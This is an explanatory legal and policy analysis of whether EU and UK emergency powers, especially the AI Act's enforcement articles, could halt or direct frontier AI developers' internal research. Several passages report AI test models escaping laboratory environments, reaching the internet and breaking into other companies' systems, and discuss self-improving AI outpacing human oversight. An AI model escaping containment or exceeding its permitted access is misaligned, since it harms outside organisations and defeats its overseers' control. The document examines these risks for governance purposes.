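# Emergency powers in the European Union and the United Kingdom that could apply to frontier AI research

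## What would it mean to halt or direct a developer's internal research?

Emergency powers let a government act faster, or intrude further, than the law ordinarily allows. The European Union, its member states and the United Kingdom all have them, and legislators wrote most of them with floods, epidemics, wars or shortages of goods in mind. People have only recently begun to ask whether any of these powers would work against frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

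A government that fears a model is dangerous can try to keep it from the public. It can also order the company to stop or change the work that produces the model. Such orders are less familiar in law, because rules on dangerous products usually apply when a product goes on sale.

### Research before release

Internal research is the training, testing and experimenting that a developer does on models it has not released outside the company. Training is a long computation, often run on many thousands of specialised chips, that adjusts a model's numerical settings (its weights) until the model performs well. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an unreleased model for its own work, such as when a programmer asks the model to repair the company's training software.

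Internal deployment can speed up internal research. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation that tests advanced models, describes how developers' AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, the agents also propose and test their own ideas. AISI calls this AI R&D automation. A more capable model can do more research, which can produce an even more capable model. If this loop ran with no human intervention, it would be what AISI and others call recursive self-improvement. Developers have not reached that point, because people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

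An emergency could start during internal research, without a product launch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). The harm came from a test, so a ban on selling the models would not have prevented it. AISI is also concerned that danger could develop more gradually, if faster research brings forward abilities that help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons before anyone has measured those abilities or tested safeguards against them.

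Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far the loop will go. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the disagreement to differing assumptions about how research works.

### The warning of November 2026

The question reached the prime minister on 29 November 2026, when AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published the next day. The directors stressed that they were very unsure, but thought AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it if development continued on its current course. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they added that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques to be adequate for substantially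 more capable systems.

Some of the letter's evidence came from the developers. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the letter, reported that Anthropic's Claude models did the main part of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Many of these figures rest on the companies' own assessments, and an hour of an agent's work may not be worth an hour of a researcher's. The directors themselves said that too little computing power, too little new training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own could slow the loop down.

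Problems can arise without full automation, however. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors those systems miss can carry over into the next generation of models. Outsiders may learn of these problems late because developers increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them. The directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relayed a Politico report.

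Emergency powers commonly depend on evidence that a danger is present or close, but evidence of danger from internal research may stay inside the company until it is too late to be of much use. Rules that depend on a sale have a similar weakness. Most duties in the EU's AI Act, for instance, depend on somebody first making a model available in the EU, so whether the Act applies to internal deployment is open to argument.

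Burnham read passages of the letter to the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November and told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. 10 Downing Street's press release on the session, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, describes the tipping point as the stage at which AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling.

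The measures he announced were mild compared with that description. He said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping the technology away from people who would misuse it. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens cyber security rules for essential services and data centres. He asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks.

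None of this was an order to a developer. But Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. This raises the question of what ministers could do before then if a developer declined a request.

Gold reported that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake told a Commons debate he led on 19 November that regulation had fallen behind, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. A parliamentarian writing for PoliticsHome announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in the UK.

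### Four kinds of order

People who want a government to "stop" a developer may have quite different orders in mind.

| Kind of order | What the authority tells the developer to do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure or inspection | Hand over test results, report an incident, admit inspectors | Carry on with all of its research |
| Market order | Keep a model off the market, or withdraw it | Train, test and use the model in-house |
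| Halt order | Stop a specified activity, such as a training run or the in-house use of a model | Anything the order does not cover |
| Direction | Carry out an activity, or carry it out in a specified way: run certain safety tests, isolate a model, move chips to other work | Anything compatible with the instruction |

A power to make one of these orders does not imply a power to make another. A public authority can go only as far as the law behind it allows, and a court can quash an order that goes further. An inspector's power to copy a company's files does not include a power to switch off its computers. A drastic power does not always include a milder one either, so a minister who can close a building may have no power to demand the documents inside it. In March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, UK ministers closed pubs and gyms by regulation, but to get more ventilators they appealed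 to manufacturers and signed contracts.

The market order is the weakest of the four for automated research, because the developer could keep using its models in research to improve them. That research might even speed up if the developer gave it the chips that would have served customers.

The effect of a halt order depends on what it covers. If it stops only a training run, a model that the company has already trained can go on writing code and designing experiments for the next one. If it stops only the in-house use of that model, researchers can still train a successor by older methods. Even a government whose aim is a halt would therefore need disclosure powers, both to learn what is running before it drafts the order and to check afterwards whether the company has obeyed.

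Directions are probably the hardest to enforce. It is much easier to check that a cluster of chips is idle than that a reluctant company is doing safety research in earnest, and the people with the skills to do that research can resign. But a direction can let useful work continue. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a similar approach for the United States. They would first set thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a developer crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing development in this way would outweigh the drawbacks. A government that made the same shift compulsory would be issuing a direction, and would need a law that allowed one. The paper's separate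 transparency proposals call for disclosure, which demands much less of a legal system.

A halt can be hard to distinguish from a direction. An order to stop training until the model passes a certain test is formally a halt, but the company can restart only by doing what the authority wants. Whether a power to halt covers such conditions depends on the wording of the law that grants it.

### Where the power has to come from

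Unlike the UK, the EU may act only within the powers that its member states have conferred on it in the treaties. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets this limit and leaves all other powers with the states. Every EU law therefore needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that gives the EU power to adopt it. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules to make its internal market work properly. The EU's Court of Justice enforces the requirement for a legal basis. In 2000 it annulled a directive banning tobacco advertising because the forerunner of Article 114 gave the EU no general power to regulate the market.

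An EU order to halt a training run would therefore have to fall within the wording of an EU law, which must itself fall within the treaties.

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union adds a further limit by stating that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not stop a French training run simply by declaring it a threat to French security. But the limit is not absolute. In 2020 the Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because a model that can mount cyberattacks is both a product safety problem, on which the EU can legislate, and a security problem, on which the states will expect to decide for themselves.

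The UK Parliament faces no such limit. It can make or repeal any law, and no court can strike down an Act of Parliament. It could ban the training of certain models, and in an emergency it could do so within days. Ministers can give a binding order only under a statute or the royal prerogative, the remnant of the Crown's old powers that covers matters such as making treaties and deploying the armed forces. They cannot enlarge the prerogative to meet a new problem. Judges advised in 1610 that the king could not create new offences by proclamation. In a 1920 dispute over a hotel that the army had requisitioned, the House of Lords held that where a statute covers a matter, ministers must act under the statute and accept its limits. A request needs no legal power, so Burnham was free to make his and a developer is free to refuse.

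Any assessment of the EU's powers has to cover what it could lawfully enact as well as what it has already enacted. In the UK, the question is almost entirely whether Parliament has already given ministers the power they want.

### Two test cases

Two invented companies help to show what any particular power would do in practice.

The London laboratory belongs to an American company. Its researchers work in London, but it trains its models mostly on computers in the United States. The Paris company is French and trains its models in a data centre in France. Both sell an older model across Europe and use an unreleased model to run much of their research.

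Suppose officials receive credible evidence that a company's unreleased model is changing its successor faster than staff can check the changes. They want the company to stop the current training run, which requires a halt order, and to use some of its chips and researchers for safety tests, which requires a direction.

The Paris company's staff and computers are both in France, so an order would be easy to deliver and police. It is harder to determine whether the EU, the French government or neither has the power to issue one. British ministers could easily serve an order on the London laboratory's managers, but the chips could keep running in another country under the parent company's control. The EU's power over the laboratory would come mainly from the laboratory's European sales. Those sales are of the older model, however, and a regulator's power over a product on the market does not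 by itself extend to the unreleased model now doing the research.

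## How much frontier AI research and computing is inside the EU and the UK?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ researchers in London, but DeepMind has an American owner and the other two have their headquarters in the United States. Most of the world's AI chips are also in the United States. The French developer Mistral is adding computers near Paris, but its models are less capable than those of the other three companies.

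### Laboratories in London

Google DeepMind is the most important of the London laboratories. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind there in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, Google's AI research group in California. The combined company develops Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. It was still based in King's Cross in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*. Hassabis is now its chair, according to 10 Downing Street.

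DeepMind does other science in Britain too. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, published in December 2025, said the company planned to open an automated laboratory in 2026 that would use robotics and Gemini to help find new superconductors. Ministers who wanted to halt work on AI models would need to word the order to exclude this kind of research.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced plans to put its largest research hub outside the US in London, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. By April the company said London was already home to its largest international hub, according to City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. Anthropic also has research staff in the city. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either company's training runs depend on people in London.

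Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the UK has no developer of its own that makes models for a wide range of tasks, and so depends on access to American and Chinese ones. This is true of ownership. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ultimately decides who may use Gemini and could move the London work on it elsewhere. Successful British-owned AI companies tend to be more specialised, such as Wayve, which makes software for driverless cars.

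But Smith was writing about access to models. A minister who needs to serve an order would care more that many of the people who build Gemini work in London, under managers whom officials could easily reach in person. Their employer, Google DeepMind, is based in the UK, although the country has no British-owned frontier developer.

### Computers in the UK

The UK's most powerful public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each is roughly equal to one H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would make Isambard-AI about 0.03% of the total. An unofficial website, *UK public-sector AI compute* (2026), counts only one other machine, Dawn in Cambridge, as measurable public research capacity. Both machines are too small to matter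 much to a frontier developer, and the government, which pays for them, could probably change what runs on them through its funding agreements, without any emergency power.

Commercial capacity is far larger, but most of it, in both the UK and the United States, serves cloud and business customers rather than frontier AI research. techUK's *Data Centres*, published by the technology industry's trade body in November 2026, put total American data-centre capacity at about 22 times the UK's, a gap of roughly 42 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts in the UK. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025, but the company does not generally publish which models it trains at which site.

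The UK's operating data centre capacity would grow about 5.8 times if companies completed every project in the pipeline, according to *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* by CITP, an academic centre that studies trade policy. The largest AI campus with planning approval is Elsham Tech Park in North Lincolnshire. The Royal Geographical Society gives its planned capacity as up to 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is half the UK's current total.

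Two of the best-known projects have already had setbacks. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. It had talked of taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, but nobody had applied for planning permission or begun building the extra capacity at Cobalt Park near Newcastle, the only site the partners had named, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported that in October Microsoft withdrew from a data centre at Loughton in Essex, where it had agreed to lease computing capacity from the London-based operator Nscale. Nscale said it was still committed to the site, but the grid connection had been delayed to the 2030s, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

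The UK government has also named five AI Growth Zones, where it offers data-centre builders help with planning and grid connections. Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs* reported that the zones at Culham and in North Wales still had no private investors in April. The government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* says that some of Britain's AI work will run in the United States, the EU and other allied countries.

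### Mistral and the EU's computers

Mistral released its Large 4 model in October 2026. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race*, it was the only European model among the world's 64 best and was roughly a year behind the leading models. A year is a large gap in this field, and on a strict definition Mistral is not a frontier developer. But if the gap stays the same, Mistral will have models like today's best by late 2027, and a French or EU order could then matter much more than it would now.

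Other model developers in the EU include Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, which makes image generators. Google and Meta have long had AI researchers in Paris. Nobody in the EU is yet close to building a world-leading general-purpose model. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Keynes mentions the idea that the EU could catch up by spending about €800 billion over three years, but suggests this is unrealistic.

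The largest public supercomputer is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany. It has about 24,000 GH200 chips, about 0.14% of the world stock, based on Stanford HAI's figure for the total. The EU and national governments funded it, mainly for science.

Private companies are building on a similar scale. *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that Mistral had lined up 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris and that Deutsche Telekom was installing almost 10,000 in Munich. Nscale said it would start with more than 12,600 chips for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal and expand to over 66,000 from 2027. These chips are newer and more powerful than JUPITER's, so the counts are not directly comparable.

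The European Commission also plans up to five "gigafactories", very large computing clusters for training and running frontier models. Soares cites an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that each would need at least 100,000 advanced chips. No public machine in the EU is close to that size. It is also unclear who would use them. In the US, a frontier laboratory often signs up as the main customer before a cluster goes ahead, but interface, a European technology think tank, warns that Europe has too few such laboratories for this approach.

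The tracker AI World lists 101 publicly known European projects. The ten largest account for more than half of the planned capacity, so a few cancellations like the one at Loughton would reduce the total considerably.

### Shares of the world's AI computing

Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, puts the EU's share of global AI computing at about 5% for 2026, against about 78% for the US, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tomorrow's market today*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, by a group of AI policy experts, also gives roughly 5%, but for all of Europe, including the UK and Norway. The group reached this figure by assuming that Europe's share had fallen from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. It measures computing by electrical power, and its list of AI sites of 10 MW or more totals about 2 GW in Europe by the end of 2026. The group says it may have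 missed some sites and counted others that won't be built. If 5% is right for all of Europe, the EU's share is presumably a little lower.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* instead tracks chips through customs records and adds those that countries make for themselves. By this estimate, as of October 2026, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had gone to the US and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% or so is split among all other countries, including those in Europe, the Gulf states, Japan and India, so a figure of about 5% for the EU is plausible.

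The UK's share is less certain. In 2025 the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* put it at about 3% of the world's computing power, or 1.8 GW. But that figure covers all computing, much of which the institute said was not designed for AI. Europe 2031 finds that most of the continent's AI computing is in the Nordic countries, so the UK's share of AI computing is probably nearer 1% than 3%, though this is a guess.

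### What an order served in London or Paris would bind

The location of a developer's computers does not determine who controls them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large machines can be used remotely, so their users may be in another country. An emergency order could concern a company, its parent, its staff, its model weights or the computers it uses, and these can all be in different places.

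| | London laboratory | Paris company |
|---|---|---|
| Company | UK subsidiary; a UK order can bind it | French company; a French order can bind it |
| Parent | American; a UK order binds it only if the statute covers foreign companies | None, though it may have foreign shareholders |
| Staff | An order can bind those in London, but not their colleagues in California | Nearly all within reach |
| Weights | Probably stored in the US, perhaps with copies elsewhere | Stored in France, but quick to copy abroad |
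| Computers | Mostly in the US, out of reach of British officials | In France, where officials can enter the building |

The law treats a subsidiary and its parent as separate companies, even if the parent owns all of the subsidiary. The London laboratory's directors would have to obey a valid order, but they have no authority over what the parent does in California.

The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 2021. The Serious Fraud Office was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company, and wanted documents that the parent held in the US. Investigators handed a formal demand to a KBR executive visiting London for a meeting. The court quashed the demand. Judges presume that an Act of Parliament does not govern what foreigners do abroad unless its wording shows that Parliament meant it to, and the court found no such intention in the Act behind the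 demand. A British company, by contrast, could be required to produce documents it kept overseas.

If ministers had a power to halt training, they could therefore probably order the London laboratory's staff to end a training run that the staff control from their desks, because the staff would be typing the command in London. But the run might not stop for long. Training software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can recover from a fault. A colleague in California could load the latest checkpoint and resume training. If staff in California had been managing the run all along, it would continue even after the British staff stopped work.

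Losing DeepMind's London researchers could still hurt the company, because they are central to it and their projects would slow down or stop until somebody else took them over. This leverage weakens as research becomes more automated. If AI agents running on chips in the United States write most of the code and run most of the experiments, the parent company would need fewer people in London.

In Paris, the order would cover nearly everything, and officials with the right legal power could cut the electricity. The company's main way to avoid a halt would be to copy the weights to another country and rent chips there, unless export controls prevented it.

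Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A government could therefore also serve the order on whoever owns the machines. A cloud company can shut off a customer who refuses to stop. Colocation sites, which CITP says make up 65% of UK data centres, supply only space and electricity, so their operators can cut the power but may not know what their tenants are running. Serving an order on either kind of company would need a law that covers it. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, would regulate data centres above a certain size.

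Ownership can also extend a government's reach beyond its borders. Nscale is based in London, so a British order might govern how it runs the Sines data centre, although the building is in Portugal and the customer is American. Portugal could act against the building directly.

An American parent company might choose to stop work everywhere, either to protect its business in Europe or because it shared the government's fears. The US government has much more power over it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered that nobody outside the US should have access to Anthropic's latest models. Hindustan Times described the order as a restriction on all non-Americans and reported that AISI was among those denied access. *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*, in The News International, reported that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, cited the US controls on Anthropic's Mythos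 model as proof that AI had become a source of conflict between states.

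## Can the Commission use the AI Act to stop a model before it is released?

The AI Act is the only EU law written with the most capable AI models in mind. It imposes duties on any company, including American ones, that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, ask a company to withdraw a model, and fine a company that refuses. Lawyers disagree about whether any of these powers apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

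The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros, far less than frontier developers now spend. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

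### From an alert to a fine

Under Article 90, the process can start when a scientific panel of independent experts sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" because it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's October 2026 report on the Act's enforcement. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to, and the Commission can also act without one. The AI Office is already watching automated research. In November it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and AI R&D automation to the Act's advisory forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

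Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if the answers were sufficient.

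Article 93 comes closest to a power to give orders. According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the need for foreign developers to have a representative in the EU;
- take mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
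- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission could ask for a model to be withdrawn before evaluating it, because only mitigation measures expressly require an evaluation first. The Commission may request compliance with certain Articles, but these do not include Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. It would have to address a breach of that Article through mitigation measures, a market measure such as withdrawal, or a fine.

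Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a requested measure, withholds information or access, or otherwise breaks the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. A company that expected to earn many billions from its next model might decide to pay the fine rather than comply. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, does not provide for a daily penalty while a developer continues to refuse, and the Act does not let Commission officials switch off a developer's computers.

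The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. These commitments could go further than anything the Commission could impose, because Article 93 does not confine them to the market. A company could promise to stop using an unreleased model in its research until the model had passed certain tests. If it broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case and move towards a fine.

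### Access to weights and machines

In May 2026, before these powers took effect, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that the Commission still had no access to Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic. The UK's AISI had already tested Mythos.

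The Commission can now require access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators may inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it, and their access can extend to every level available to the developer's own employees. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds to keep the access usable, and can make the company turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The access it requests has to suit the aims of the evaluation.

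Staff-level access would be ideal for examining internal research, because evaluators could see an unreleased model much as the company's researchers do. But Article 92 allows evaluations only of a "general-purpose AI model", and an unreleased model may not meet the Act's definition of one.

The AI Office also needs people who can use this access. Its enforcement unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Office can appoint outside experts, but must first consider their links with developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

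### How quickly could the Commission act?

The Act sets no deadline for the Commission at any stage, but it guarantees the developer time to respond. The developer normally has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission requests a measure, under a rule taken from EU product safety law. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft rules had allowed 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

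If the company fought every step, a case would probably take more than a year, whereas a training run might be over in months. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and fined it in December 2025.

The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, which means that the evidence points that way at first sight. The regulation's one example of an interim measure is keeping a model off the market. It does not present this as the only option, so the Commission could argue that it may also suspend a model's in-house use.

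A developer could ask the EU courts to annul an interim order on the ground that the Commission lacked the power to issue it. The AI Act, which Parliament and the member states passed, gives the Commission a power to "request" measures, but the power to "order" them appears only in the Commission's own implementing regulation, which is meant to fill in procedural details. Under the treaties, such a regulation cannot add essential new rules to the law it implements. The penalty for disobeying an interim order is also unclear, because Article 101 lists failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim orders.

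The Commission could cite as precedent the *Camera Care* case of 1980, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to have any effect. A final decision about a dangerous model could also come too late. But the power in *Camera Care* protected the Commission's ability to order a company to end an infringement, and it is debatable whether a power to make requests also supports interim orders.

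### Enforcement since August 2026

In the summer's incidents, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq. Mondaq reports that one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the security questions covered whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

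The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates this approach to October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that specific questions went out on Friday 6 November. In an interview reported in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she said the questions covered how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

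The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Almost five months passed between OpenAI's public disclosure of the incident and the earliest possible opening of proceedings. The Commission has not announced an evaluation, an Article 93 request or a fine in either case.

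The companies could argue in their defence that the incidents happened during testing, and that the Act exempts some research and testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would depend on how the Act defines its scope.

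### The exclusions for research

Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. For AI systems, which combine a model with other software so that people can use it, the Act also applies when a company puts a system "into service", which can include supplying it for the company's own use. The legislature did not extend this phrase to models.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Zhang Ying, in a 2026 article for Internet Law Review, reads this together with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", both of which depend on supplying the model in the EU. On this reading, a company that has only tested a model in-house is not yet a provider, so most of the duties do not yet apply to it.

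Two exemptions in Article 2 apply to both models and systems. One of them, Article 2(8), exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is on the market or in service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A model that accidentally escapes onto the open internet is in the real world, but its escape is hard to fit into that definition.

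Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A developer whose unreleased model does only AI research might rely on this exemption, and might also argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom.

### The argument that internal deployment is covered

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act nevertheless covers most internal deployment. He reasons that a model needs access to code, data and chips to be useful in research, and that a model connected to such tools is part of an AI system. On his reading, a developer that makes this system available to its own staff in the EU puts it into service. Under Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, a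 model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. He concludes that the exclusions for research before that point no longer apply, even though no customer has used the model.

On this reading, the Act does not apply to earlier development, because Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model is deployed, either in-house or publicly. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers everything up to deployment, including pre-training (the first, longest stage of training) and the fine-tuning that follows, or only some of these stages.

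He reads the scientific research exemption narrowly. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither, so he looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and has a separate category for research aimed at products and processes. By analogy, a small model trained to study how deceptive behaviour arises would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not.

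The analogy has limits. Pistillo concedes that CERN's Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and that scientific research under EU data protection law is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded research. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the analogy, because a company would struggle to show that a model has science as its "sole purpose" if the model helps to build the company's next commercial product.

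Pistillo also points out that, on the opposite view, the Act could apply to a company's in-house use of a system built on a narrow, weak model but not to its in-house use of its most capable model, which would be an odd result.

### The strongest reply

The argument is weakest where it relies on Recital 97. A recital can help a court interpret an Article but cannot override it. Pistillo himself applies this rule when he rejects a wider research exemption that Recital 109 seems to offer. If the Articles apply only once a developer has placed a model on the market, a company can argue that a recital is not enough to count a model as placed on the market when it has not been.

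Recital 97 also helps the developer. It exempts purely internal processes from the duties on models, provided that these processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It also excludes models used solely for research and development before they reach the market. A model used only to run AI experiments fits this second exclusion well. Pistillo replies that the model is already on the market by the time it runs them, but that is the point in dispute.

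The threat of fines also favours the developer, because the Court of Justice held in 1984 that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. That basis is hard to call clear when Pistillo describes whether the Act applies to internal deployment as an open question.

The European Commission reads Recital 97 more strictly than the developers do. In its questions and answers, it argues that the exception for internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk, because another sentence of the recital says such models should always be subject to the "relevant obligations". Nearly all frontier models are in this class, so on this reading the exception would be of little use to their developers. A court would still have to decide which obligations are relevant to a model used only for research.

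### The life-cycle argument

The Commission could also argue, without relying on internal deployment, that Article 55 applies before release. The article requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its use. The word "development" would have little effect if this duty began only on the day of release.

Article 52 can also apply before a model is finished. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so they can know this before training ends and perhaps before it starts.

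In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes later development by the same company. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, takes the same approach and calls for risk assessments throughout the life cycle, including before release. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen defended the Act in October by saying that its rules cover the life cycle of models.

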